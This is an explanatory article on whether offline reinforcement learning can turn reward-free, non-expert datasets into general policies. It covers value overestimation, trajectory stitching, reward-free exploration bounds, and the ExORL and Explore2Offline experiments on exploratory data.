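# Can offline reinforcement learning turn reward-free, non-expert data into general and useful policies?

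## Learning from recorded behaviour without rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each decision, and training adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. Normally the agent learns by trial and error, sometimes over billions of attempts. In offline reinforcement learning, it learns only from a fixed record of earlier behaviour. The appeal is clearest where experiments are dangerous or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where doctors could not let a half-trained program treat patients but do have the treatment histories of past patients.

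A harder version of the problem starts with data that has no rewards and was not produced by experts. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) ask whether a large amount of this data can be used to train a generalist agent that adapts immediately to any new task. Several of the founding experiments on this question date from 2022 to 2024, and work continues.

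### States, actions and values

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a simulated two-legged walker, it might list the angles and speeds of the joints. An action is what the agent does in that state, which for the walker is the force it applies at each joint. A transition is one step of experience, made up of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A trajectory is a run of consecutive transitions. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state.

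A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and the agent earns a single reward of 1 at the end of its route. The reward counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route scores higher.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect after taking that action and following a given policy thereafter. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy needs no map and no plan, because it can simply take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The standard way to estimate these numbers is to repeat the Bellman update:

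Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and reached state s′, and the maximum is over every action a′ available in s′. An action is worth the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the best next action. A neural network usually stores the Q-values, and training moves its output towards the right-hand side. Because the right-hand side contains another of the network's own estimates, the update can carry both value and mistakes back from one recorded step to the step before it.

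### Offline, reward-free and non-expert

Three properties of the data and the training are easy to run together.

An offline agent learns from a static dataset and does not act until training is over. Many algorithms reuse old data while still collecting new data, but Levine and colleagues reserve the term "offline" for learning with no new collection. They cite QT-Opt, a system that learned robotic grasping by Q-learning from about 500,000 logged attempts and improved considerably once it could practise.

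Here, "reward-free" describes data that records states, actions and next states without rewards or task labels. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the term to the training objective. It classifies a method that generates random rewards and trains on them as "pseudo reward-free", even if the dataset contains no rewards.

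Non-expert data comes from an agent that was exploring, acting at random or only partly competent. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) divides datasets by whether the recorded behaviour was already optimal for the test task. Imitation is enough if it was, but otherwise the agent has to find behaviour better than any in the data. Jeen considers the second case the interesting one because records of mediocre control are plentiful. Expertise also depends on the task, so a flawless recording of running is non-expert data for teaching a walker to stand still.

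Offline learning, missing rewards and non-expert data can each occur without the others. Logs from a building's heating controller that include energy bills are offline data with a reward and probably no expertise. A surgeon's recorded hand movements are expert data without rewards. A program that explores a simulator in search of novelty learns without rewards, but does so online.

Learning from offline, reward-free, non-expert data depends heavily on coverage, meaning how much of the task-relevant state and action space appears in the dataset. No algorithm can be relied on to discover a high-reward region that the recordings never enter. Levine and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming adequate coverage, and said they knew of no non-trivial conditions on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy.

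### Relabelling

An ordinary offline algorithm can learn from a dataset without rewards if somebody adds the rewards later. Relabelling means computing a new task's reward for every stored transition. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) built their ExORL experiments on this step in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. An exploring agent first collects a dataset with no task in view. The researchers then relabel a copy of the data for a chosen task and train an offline algorithm on it. In their simplest illustration, a small mass moves through a maze. They relabel one exploratory dataset for four goal positions and train a separate policy for each.

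The step is sound because the reward does not affect the physics. A push to the left moves the mass to the same place whatever the goal is, so a transition the agent recorded for no purpose is as informative about the effects of actions as one it recorded on the way to the goal. Even a fall is useful, because under a reward for walking it becomes an example of what to avoid.

Yarats and colleagues do not claim to have invented the procedure, which remains common. *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for learning to reach goals from unlabelled data, provides five evaluation goals per environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) turns each goal into a separate task by relabelling the stored transitions with the reward for that goal.

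Relabelling has limits that no algorithm removes. The reward must be computable from the recorded data, so if a kitchen robot's sensors do not register whether a glass cracked, no formula can penalise cracking it. Relabelling also adds no new behaviour. If the walker spent the whole recording on the floor, a reward for running will be zero at every step. Each new reward also requires another full training run, which is manageable for four goals but impractical for thousands.

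### Why untried actions look too good

The Bellman update takes a maximum over all actions available in the next state, including actions that were never tried there. Suppose the agent moves from state X to state Y and receives no reward for the move. The data contain one action in Y, which the network correctly values at 5. Another action in Y is really worth 1 but never occurs in the data, and the network, which still has to output a value for it, outputs 8. With a discount of 0.9, the correct value of the move from X is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the update uses the 8 and gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The state before X is then valued at 6.48 instead of 4.05, and the error spreads back along every recorded path that leads to Y. When the policy reaches Y, it takes the untried action and earns 1 instead of the 5 it would have earned from the recorded action.

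Value overestimation is the error of assigning high Q-values to actions the dataset never shows. A network's estimates for unfamiliar actions will be too low about as often as too high, but taking the maximum over actions favours the ones that are too high. The more untried actions there are, the more likely it is that at least one estimate is far too high.

An online agent corrects such errors by trying the action, receiving 1 and discarding the 8. An offline agent cannot try the action, and Levine and colleagues explain that its errors build up with each round of training. The underlying problem is distribution shift, the difference between the inputs a network was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. This shift occurs during training because the update uses only recorded states but pairs them with actions the new policy chooses. When the finished policy runs, it also reaches states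 that are not in the recordings.

Levine and colleagues illustrate the damage with an experiment in which Kumar and colleagues (2019) trained a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, offline on a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah. The return, which is the total reward the policy actually earns, rose at first and then fell sharply during training. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so it does not seem to be ordinary overfitting. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023) found the same gap between predicted and actual returns in a maze where the best possible return is 1000. As their datasets became smaller and less varied, the network's predicted Q-values rose while the policies' actual returns stayed low.

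The usual remedy is conservatism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions absent from the data or keeping the policy close to the data. This limits the learned policy, especially when the data is non-expert. Levine and colleagues warn that the policy that produced the data, and every policy close to it, may be far worse than the best policy the same data could support. Overestimation also remains an open problem. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the same shift and proposes computing the update from actions with less uncertain value estimates.

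### Copying and stitching

Behaviour cloning avoids bad value estimates by not estimating values at all. It uses supervised learning on the recordings to predict the action that the recorded agent took in a given state. *Model-based trajectory stitching for improved behavioural cloning and its applications* (2022) calls it one of the simplest imitation methods, and it needs neither rewards nor further interaction.

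A cloned policy can do badly even when it learns from optimal actions, because one mistake can carry it to a state with no recorded example, where it may keep making mistakes. Levine and colleagues present a theorem, taken from earlier work by Ross and colleagues, that bounds the number of mistakes over H steps for a policy that errs on a fraction ε of the recorded states. Apart from a constant, the best possible bound is H²ε. It would improve to Hε if the learner could also obtain correct actions for the states it reaches itself. For 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bounds are 100 mistakes and 1 mistake. The first guarantees nothing, since a policy cannot make more than 100 mistakes in 100 steps.

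Cloning has a more basic problem with non-expert data. Suppose an agent must travel from A to C, but no recorded trajectory makes the whole trip. Some trajectories run from A to B and then turn off to a dead end, D. Others start elsewhere, pass through B and reach C. If nine in ten of the trajectories through B turn off to D, a cloned policy gets from A to B and then turns off in the same proportion, so it reaches C about one time in ten. Training only on the trajectories that reach C does not help, because none of them starts at A, and the clone then has no example of what to do there.

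Value learning can solve this. After the data is relabelled with a reward of 1 for arriving at C, the update gives the move from B to C a value of 1 and the move from B to D a value of 0. With a discount of 0.9, it then values the move from A to B at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because it uses the highest value at B, no matter which trajectory contains that move or how rarely it appears. A policy that follows the highest values goes from A to B to C. This is an example of stitching, which combines parts of different trajectories into a route that none of them contains.

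Researchers build datasets to test whether a method can combine parts of different trajectories. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) describes mazes divided into small regions. Each recorded trajectory stays inside one region, and neighbouring regions overlap by a single block, so a route through more than one region has to switch trajectories at the overlap.

Stitching can also make behaviour cloning work. *BATS* (2022) tested this on mountain car, a standard control problem, using a small dataset of mostly random actions and five expert trajectories. Behaviour cloning failed on the original data. The BATS algorithm used a learned model of the environment to join pieces of the recorded trajectories into new ones, and cloning the result reliably earned a return of 95, where 90 counts as solved. The dataset included expert runs, so the test does not show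 whether stitching helps without them.

The A, B, C example is an easy case for value learning because both sets of trajectories pass through exactly the same B. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, call this exact stitching and note that it rarely happens outside small problems. A fly in an empty room, for example, almost never crosses its own path, although an ant on a sheet of paper often does. If one trajectory goes through B and another only passes close by, value learning can carry value from one to the other only if the network treats the two states as similar.

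Their experiments qualify the textbook account further. They trained agents to carry boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then asked for a move to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two familiar moves in a row. In another test, agents that had practised with some boxes already in place had to move all of them. Methods that learn from observed returns, without relying on their own estimates as Bellman updates do, also managed some stitching, and Bellman-style methods sometimes failed when there were several boxes. Network size made a much bigger difference than the kind of method. The agents gathered their own data, so the result bears on offline learning only indirectly, but it suggests that a failure to stitch may come from a network that is too small as well as from the wrong algorithm.

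### Goals and structured rewards

The maze and the A, B, C example are goal-reaching tasks, in which the only objective is to reach a specified state. The reward can be as simple as 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In a structured-reward task, the reward depends on behaviour over many states. For example, a running walker earns reward for its speed at every step, and no single state completes the task. Driving a loop around a block is another example. A policy that can reach any point on the loop will go to the point it is given and stop, without completing the loop.

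Goal-reaching tasks are a much smaller family than the tasks that reward functions can define. A grid of 100 cells has 100 possible goals, but if each cell can carry a reward of either 0 or 1, there are 2¹⁰⁰ reward functions, about 10³⁰. Many of these have the same optimal behaviour, as Di Ventura and colleagues note of reward functions in general, but the gap is still enormous. This difference also makes it awkward to compare goal-reaching methods with more general ones. When Jeen and colleagues ran a goal-reaching method on walking tasks, they had no goal to give it, so they used the labelled state with the highest reward.

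Learning to reach goals is also difficult because the reward may be hundreds of steps away, in which case nearly every stored transition is labelled 0.

### What "general" and "useful" mean

Generality depends on how many different rewards one dataset can serve. One approach is to relabel the data for each new reward and train again. Zero-shot RL is more ambitious because it trains an agent once without rewards, and the agent must then produce a policy for a new reward without further learning or planning. In their set-up, Jeen and colleagues give the agent the new reward as a formula or as at most 10,000 states labelled with their rewards.

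Di Ventura and colleagues formally define the aim as learning good policies for every reward in a set that the designer specifies, without knowing the test rewards during training. The set may include all possible rewards or only a few, so a claim of generality means little without a description of the set. Papers in this field often refer to "any" task, but the main comparison by Jeen and colleagues covers 17 tasks in four simulated environments.

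A score also needs a reference, usually the topline, which is the score of a method trained on the test task's own rewards. If the topline method learns from the same offline dataset, a matching score means that the zero-shot method lost little by not knowing the reward in advance, but the dataset may still have been poor. If the topline method learns online, through its own trials, the gap between the scores also reflects whatever the dataset lacked.

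A policy's usefulness depends on its absolute performance. If the best possible return is 1000, the topline earns 300 and a zero-shot policy earns 240, the zero-shot policy achieves 80 per cent of the topline's return, but the walker is still on the floor. The environment matters as much as the return. Simulated benchmarks can supply large, varied datasets and full knowledge of the state, whereas Jeen argues that real datasets are usually small and repetitive, and that real sensors capture only part of the state.

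## How much data guarantees a good policy for every reward

A dataset without rewards can yield a good policy for every task only if it covers the states and actions that a good policy for each task would need. Theoretical results for environments with finitely many states and actions show that the amount of data required is manageable when the agent explores deliberately, but can be extremely large when it acts at random.

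### Exploring first and planning later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the problem into two phases. During exploration, the agent runs episodes of H steps each and records its states and actions but receives no rewards. During planning, it receives a reward function, which may be chosen to be difficult, and must compute a good policy from the recordings alone. The environment has S states and A actions, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the return, or total reward per episode, is at most H. A policy is good if its expected return is within ε of the best possible.

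Their algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, plus a term that matters little when ε is small. The same recordings then suffice for every reward function. They also proved that no algorithm can give this guarantee with fewer than about S²AH²/ε² episodes. These bounds leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and they differ only in the power of H. An agent that knows its one reward in advance needs about SAH²/ε² episodes, so not knowing the reward multiplies the number of episodes needed by about S, or roughly 100 on a grid of 100 cells.

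The proof has to deal with states that the agent can hardly ever reach, because no realistic amount of data would give good estimates there. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ, where δ = ε/(2SH²). The algorithm can ignore insignificant states and lose at most SH²δ = ε/2 in reward, because there are at most SH combinations of state and step, the agent reaches each insignificant one with probability below δ, and reaching one loses at most H.

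For each state and step, the algorithm defines a reward that is 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. An ordinary online learner then finds policies that reach that state at that step. Once there, these policies choose an action uniformly at random, so that every action gets tried. The algorithm collects its dataset by repeatedly drawing a policy from the pool of all these policies and running it.

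The policies aimed at any one target make up 1/(SH) of the pool. They reach the target with at least half the best achievable probability, then take each action with probability 1/A. The data therefore contain each action in each significant state at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would occur under any policy.

The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting observed transitions, then plans in the estimated model. With enough data, the model predicts the return of every policy under every reward to within ε, so the best policy in the model is nearly the best in reality. The chosen policy's return is guaranteed to be within 3ε of optimal, which allows ε for error in the optimal policy's estimated return, ε for error in the chosen policy's estimated return and ε for imprecise planning.

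The lower bound shows why the extra factor of S is unavoidable. Suppose the agent makes one move and lands in one of many final states, all almost equally likely, and each action shifts the odds slightly. With one known reward, the agent only needs to estimate each action's average reward. If any reward might come later, it needs to estimate the probability of nearly every final state for each action, because an error in any of these probabilities would matter for some reward.

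### When the possible rewards are few

Jin and colleagues left open whether covering only a short list of rewards would take less data than covering every reward. Later work showed that it does. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes when ε is small and the reward comes from a fixed class of moderate size. The paper also proves that covering every reward takes at least about S²AH³/ε² episodes if the transition probabilities may change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 already matched that bound, so this part of the theory is essentially complete.

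Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, removed the restriction to small ε for an agent that knows a list of M rewards while it explores. In each episode, their agent pursues one reward drawn from the list, but every transition it records improves a model that all M rewards share. The algorithm then becomes more likely to draw rewards whose optimistic and cautious value estimates are still far apart. Learning good policies for all M rewards takes only about log M times as much data as learning one for a single reward.

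| What the agent knows while exploring | Episodes needed | Example: 100 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its one reward | SAH³/ε² | 80 million |
| A list of M rewards | SAH³ log M/ε² | 550 million for 1,000 rewards |
| Nothing about the reward | S²AH³/ε² | 8 billion |

The missing constants make the absolute numbers in the last column unreliable, but the ratios are informative. A thousand tasks require about seven times as much data as one, and all tasks require 100 times as much. The logarithm also explains why the data requirement stops growing. A 100-cell grid has 2¹⁰⁰ zero-or-one rewards, and the natural logarithm of that number is 69, already close to S.

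### Measuring how well a fixed dataset fits a task

All these guarantees apply to an agent that chooses how it explores. The amount of data an offline learner needs depends on how closely the recordings match the policy it is looking for.

The concentrability ratio measures this match. For a given state and action, it is how often a policy visits them divided by how often they appear in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) summarises a policy by its largest ratio over all states and actions, which is called C* for the best policy. C* is 1 if an expert produced the data, and infinite if the best policy needs an action that the data never contain.

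One dataset can have very different ratios for different tasks. If 99 per cent of the recorded steps match what a good running policy does and 1 per cent match what a good standing policy does, the ratio is about 1 for running and about 100 for standing.

A small C* is enough for an offline learner if it is pessimistic, which is the theorists' version of conservatism. Rashidinejad and colleagues explain this with a choice between actions that give immediate rewards. The best action always gives 0.5. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain 1,000 tries of the best action and a single try of another that happened to give 1, the other action has the higher average, 1 against 0.5. A pessimistic learner subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks as the number of tries grows. With ten actions and a 1 per cent tolerance for error, their formula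 gives a penalty of about 1.95 after one try and 0.06 after 1,000. The best action then scores 0.44 and the other −0.95, so the learner picks the best action.

The same idea works over many steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, subtracted such a penalty at every step of planning and proved that the error depends only on how well the data cover the best policy's path. In the analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to C*, so the standing task in the example above would need about 100 times as much data as the running task. The penalty cannot make up for very poor coverage of the best policy's path. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a model with only five features, where a C* of 10,000 still makes the guarantee empty.

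These results assume one known reward. If the reward is chosen after the data is collected, the dataset needs a small ratio for a good policy under every reward that might be chosen. This may be a modest requirement for a few candidate tasks, but for all rewards it amounts to covering every policy, because any fixed policy is the best one for some reward. An example is the reward that gives 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy would choose, and 0 otherwise.

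### A lock with twenty moves

A small example shows how badly random data can fail. A lock has two buttons and opens after 20 correct presses in a row. Each correct press moves it forward one position, and a wrong press jams it until the next episode. The only reward comes when the lock opens.

Random pressing opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. A dataset of 1,000 random episodes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a success. A 50 per cent chance would take about 727,000 episodes.

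About one of the 1,000 episodes gets the first ten presses right, so roughly the first half of the code can still be learned from the data. Relabelling cannot recover the second half because the reward for opening the lock is 0 at every stored transition, and stitching cannot because no recorded trajectory contains the later positions.

An agent that uses earlier episodes to choose its presses learns the whole code after at most 20 failures, without any reward. It repeats the presses it knows are correct and guesses the rest. Each failure reveals one more correct press, because if one button jams the lock, the other must be right.

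The quantity of data is not the problem here, because 1,000 single presses would be enough if somebody could set the lock to a random position before each one. The presses would cover each of the 40 combinations of position and button about 25 times, so a learner could work out the entire code even though no recording would show the lock opening.

A policy that opens the lock makes the final correct press in every episode, while random play makes it in one episode out of 2²⁰, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about a million. The lock has 21 states (20 positions and the jammed state). The 2020 exploration method guarantees a ratio of at most 2 × 21 × 2 × 20, or 1,680, for every significant state and action in an environment of that size.

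### The price of passive data

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) generalized this kind of example in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that when the data come from a logging policy, meaning one chosen without any knowledge of the environment and never adjusted, guaranteeing a return within ε of the best requires at least about A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes. With two actions (A), 21 states (S) and 20 steps (H), A^min(S−1, H) is 2²⁰, the same figure as for the lock. Their datasets include rewards, so missing reward labels don't cause this difficulty.

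The exponent is the smaller of S−1 and H because a route to a state never needs to visit any state twice, so it takes at most S−1 moves, and it must also fit within H steps. Passive data can therefore be enough if the episodes are short or there are few states, but the amount needed grows exponentially when both increase together.

Two of their other results concern non-expert data. Choosing actions uniformly at random is the best logging policy in the worst case, because any other policy favours some actions, and the correct sequence might consist of the ones it neglects. Even if the logging policy already comes within 2ε of the best return, guaranteeing a policy within ε still takes exponentially many episodes. Recordings of a competent agent can therefore be almost useless for improving on that agent if the improvement requires a long sequence of actions that it rarely follows.

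By the log M result, an agent that explores needs far less data if it prepares only for the tasks people care about. But random data fail on the lock even though it has just one task, known in advance. For a fixed dataset, the number of rewards therefore matters less than whether any of them requires behaviour that the data almost never contain.

These are worst-case results, and the lock is an unusually unforgiving environment. If a wrong press only moved it back one position, and an episode could last as long as necessary, random pressing would open it after 420 presses on average. A robot wandering around a room can usually retrace its steps, but one that has fallen over and cannot get up is stuck, much like the jammed lock.

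### Beyond a finite table

Most of these results assume that the learner can list the states and count visits to each. If a simulated walker's state consisted of 20 continuous measurements, each rounded to one of ten values, S would be 10²⁰, and a bound containing S² would be useless.

One way to keep the amount of data needed from growing with the number of states is to assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of states and actions. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) gives an exploration algorithm for this case that needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that in such environments, not knowing the reward does not increase the number of episodes needed.

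The log M result makes this plausible. If d numbers describe a reward and each number takes one of ten values, there are 10ᵈ rewards, whose logarithm is only about 2.3d. Some practical zero-shot methods also compress each reward into a short task vector, but they must learn their features from the data, whereas these theorems assume good features.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* shows that learning from passive data can still require an exponential amount of data when the Q-values are linear in known features. Unlike in the lock, placing the samples freely does not solve the problem. The bound holds even if the learner sees exact rewards and transitions and the data distribution is the best one that could be chosen in advance.

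Work from 2025 offers more favourable results under stronger assumptions. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) analyses offline learning from several tasks that share one set of learned features and differ only in how they weight them. A new task that fits the same features needs less data than it would on its own, since only its weights remain to be learned. The analysis still depends on concentrability. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, describes a guarantee for linear features that requires coverage of only one good policy. It also notes that nobody has settled whether offline learning is possible when the features can represent the value of every policy and the data come from running a policy and cover one good policy.

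None of this predicts how a large neural network will behave on a particular dataset. A network treats similar states alike, so it may need far less data than a table, but it is also prone to overestimating values. In practice researchers have to test it, and Xiao and colleagues warned that the tests available in 2021 were poorly suited to the question. The promising results they examined almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data favour algorithms that stay close to the recorded behaviour, and they show little about how algorithms perform when the recorded agent was merely exploring.

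## The ExORL experiment on exploratory data

The main public datasets for offline learning used to have a related weakness. Yarats and colleagues explained in 2022 that D4RL and RL Unplugged consist mostly of recordings of agents that were each learning one task. The recordings cover either everything an agent did during training or the behaviour of a single snapshot of it. The researchers who built the datasets then tested offline algorithms on the same task. D4RL also includes some demonstrations and goal-directed recordings.

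Part of such a recording already shows the task done fairly well, so behaviour cloning often scores highly. So does a single step of policy improvement, which estimates the Q-values of the recorded policy and shifts the policy once towards actions with higher estimated values. Neither method has to improve the policy repeatedly, so a high score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new task.

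ExORL, short for Exploratory data for Offline RL, collects data without a specified task and relabels it with rewards afterwards, so data collection is not tied to the task used for testing.

### Nine ways to collect data

Yarats and colleagues used twelve tasks in five environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated physics problems. The Walker, a flat, two-legged body, has to stand, walk, run or flip, and the Cheetah has to run forwards or backwards. In the other environments, a small mass has to reach one of four corners of a maze, the Jaco robot arm has to reach a target, and a cart has to swing up a pole. These are fairly small problems. The Walker's state has 18 numbers, the Jaco arm's has 55, and no action has more than six.

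Each of the nine collectors acted for a million steps, or 1,000 episodes, without seeing a task reward. One chose actions at random. The other eight came from an earlier benchmark for exploration algorithms, and each computed its own internal reward.

| Collector | Family | What the internal reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| ICM | Curiosity | Reaching next states that a learned model predicts badly |
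| Disagreement | Curiosity | Trying things on which five learned models make different predictions |
| RND | Curiosity | Reaching states that a network has not yet learned to recognise |
| APT | Coverage | Reaching states far from their nearest neighbours in the data |
| Proto | Coverage | The same, in a learned space organised around 512 prototypes |
| DIAYN | Skill diversity | Behaving so that a classifier can tell which of 16 skills is active |
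| SMM | Skill diversity | Visiting states that are rarer than a target distribution requires |
| APS | Skill diversity | Learning distinct skills while also covering new states |
| Random | None | Nothing |

The curiosity methods treat prediction error as a sign of novelty. In RND (random network distillation), a network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The second network's error is larger on states unlike those it has trained on, so the error can serve as a reward. As the second network trains on states from a region, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on.

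ICM (intrinsic curiosity module) rewards errors in predicting the result of an action. A known flaw is that a randomly flickering light stays unpredictable however long the model trains, so it keeps producing reward. Disagreement avoids this by rewarding differences between the predictions of five models. Once all five have learned the average flicker, they make the same prediction and the reward disappears.

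Because the internal reward keeps shifting, an explorer's final policy can visit a much narrower range of states than the explorer did over its whole training history. In *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) found that several explorers visited many areas of small, multi-room mazes during training, but their final policies stayed mostly in one area. ExORL avoids this problem by using the whole history as its dataset. When Yarats and colleagues trained on only the later parts of an ICM recording, they found that the early transitions mattered too.

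### Five ways to learn from it

Behaviour cloning (BC) served as the baseline. TD3, a standard online learning algorithm, trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate in the Bellman update, which reduces value overestimation. However, it does not keep its policy near the recorded actions.

The other three algorithms add conservatism to learning from Q-values, each in its own way:

- TD3+BC is TD3 with a penalty for the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded action.
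- CRR (critic regularized regression) clones only those recorded actions whose estimated value is better than the current policy's average.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) pushes down the Q-values of actions that the data do not support.

Each run consisted of 500,000 training updates, which took about two hours on one graphics processor. Yarats and colleagues then tested the policy for ten episodes and averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds.

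### Plain TD3 usually wins

The ExORL experiments started with one task in each of three environments: Cartpole Swingup, Jaco Reach and Cheetah Run. Plain TD3 usually scored higher than the offline algorithms TD3+BC, CRR and CQL, even though it was designed for online learning. On Cartpole and Jaco, offline training on exploratory data did at least as well as online training on the task.

The ExORL paper hypothesizes that varied data reduce overestimation and allow more stitching. If the data contain many different actions in each region of the state space, the action TD3 prefers is probably close to one that the explorer tried.

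Staying close to the data also has a drawback when the recorded behaviour has no purpose. Suppose the Walker's recordings of some posture contain as many hard pushes forwards as backwards. The penalty in TD3+BC is smallest for the average of the two, which is no push at all, even if only the forward push helps with walking.

Yarats and colleagues also tested reuse on the Walker by relabelling each collector's single dataset with rewards for standing, walking and running. The best policies nearly solved Stand and Walk, although the data was collected without information about either task. Data from ICM, Proto and APS led to similar scores, all much higher than those from random actions.

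### Where exploration fell short

Results were weaker on the harder running tasks. The policies for Cheetah Run stayed well below the best achievable score, whichever collector supplied the data. Yarats and colleagues think the explorers spent too little time in the high-reward parts of a fairly large state space. This is plausible because a fast gait requires many well-timed actions in a row, and an agent seeking novelty has no reason to keep up a gait once it is familiar. The problem was milder on Walker Run, where the policies made progress but remained further from optimal than those for Stand and Walk.

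The oddest result came from the Jaco arm, where random actions produced better data than all eight exploration algorithms. The algorithms drove the arm to unusual positions outside its workspace, where there was little reward. Random actions largely cancel out, so the hand stayed near its starting point, which happened to be a useful place. The algorithms may well have covered more of the state space, but less of the part that mattered for the task.

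### Comparing with data from a trained agent

ExORL's most quoted result compares two datasets from the Walker environment. One was the full training history of a TD3 agent learning to stand, and the other was collected by Proto, an exploration method that had no task. Yarats and colleagues relabelled both with rewards for Stand, Walk, Run and Flip, then trained plain TD3 on each. Average performance across the four tasks was 106 per cent higher with the Proto data.

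The comparison covers one collector, one learner and one body, and standing is about the narrowest behaviour an agent could have practised. Using TD3 probably widened the gap too, because TD3+BC was the strongest algorithm on data from task-trained agents. Some of TD3's poor performance on that data may therefore come from value overestimation as well as from missing behaviour. Still, TD3+BC's conservatism could not make up for what the data lacked, and all the learners tested did badly when they had to transfer from a trained agent's data to a new task.

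They also trained an agent on the sum of the task reward and Proto's exploration reward. On the Walker, data from an agent that practised standing in this way was good enough for learning to walk. On the Cheetah, data from an agent that practised running forwards was not good enough for learning to run backwards. They explain that a walker has to stand before it can walk, whereas running forwards and running backwards involve very different states. Adding an exploration reward widens the data around the practised task, but the data may still not cover a very different task.

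Mixing finished datasets worked better. Yarats and colleagues kept the total at a million transitions and varied the share that came from Proto. With 25 per cent exploratory data, TD3 did nearly as well on the transfer tasks as it did with 100 per cent. On the original task, even a fairly small share was enough for TD3 to match TD3+BC trained only on the task-directed data. BC and TD3+BC gained much less from the mixture because they stay close to the recorded behaviour, which works poorly when the data combine several behaviours and few of them serve the test task.

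### How far more data helps

For the Walker, dataset sizes ranged from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. Scores generally rose with dataset size for all nine collectors and all five learners. DIAYN's data gave the best results at small sizes, and ICM's data did best at large sizes. Scores improved with size even for random data, which suggests that walking is not a difficult exploration problem for the Walker.

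On Walker Run, the gains had begun to level off by 10 million transitions, ten times the standard amount, and the scores were still below optimal. More of the same exploration was therefore unlikely to close the gap. For some other tasks, a modest amount of varied data is enough, as the 25 per cent result shows.

### The Explore2Offline study

Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues ran a similar experiment, Explore2Offline, at the same time and described it in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They focused on comparing collectors and used a single learner, a variant of CRR. Their 14 tasks came from four environments: a ball and cup, a finger that turns an object, a two-jointed arm called Reacher, and the Walker. Half of the tasks were harder variants with restricted starting positions or sparser rewards. The largest datasets had 5 million transitions.

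They also introduced Intrinsic Model Predictive Control, a data collector that plans. Ordinary curiosity methods learn which states are novel by visiting them. Intrinsic Model Predictive Control learns a model of the environment, imagines several sequences of actions, and scores the imagined states for novelty. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Not every curiosity reward works with this method. RND can score an imagined state, but ICM needs the real next state to compute its error.

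The table gives some of their scores, out of a maximum of 1,000. The last column shows CRR's scores when trained on data from an agent that was learning the test task.

| Task | Best data collected without a task | Random data | Data from an agent learning the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup Catch | 978 | 943 | 986 |
| Ball-in-Cup Catch, restricted start | 965 | 0 | 975 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 977 | 544 | 978 |
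| Reacher Hard | 782 | 428 | 752 |
| Walker Stand | 627 | 298 | 993 |
| Walker Walk | 456 | 147 | 980 |

Task-free data solved everything except the Walker tasks. The two ball-in-cup rows show how much starting positions can raise the score from random data. In the standard version, random actions sometimes lead to a catch, and CRR can learn from those episodes. Restricting the start removes the easy catches. As in the combination lock, though on a smaller scale, random data then fails, with its score dropping from 943 to 0, while the best exploration data still gives 965.

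Averaged over all tasks, though, random data came close to the curiosity methods, and it was a strong baseline for datasets below 100,000 transitions. The planning method combined with RND had the best average on the largest datasets, but it did not consistently score highest. Scores varied more between tasks than between data collection methods.

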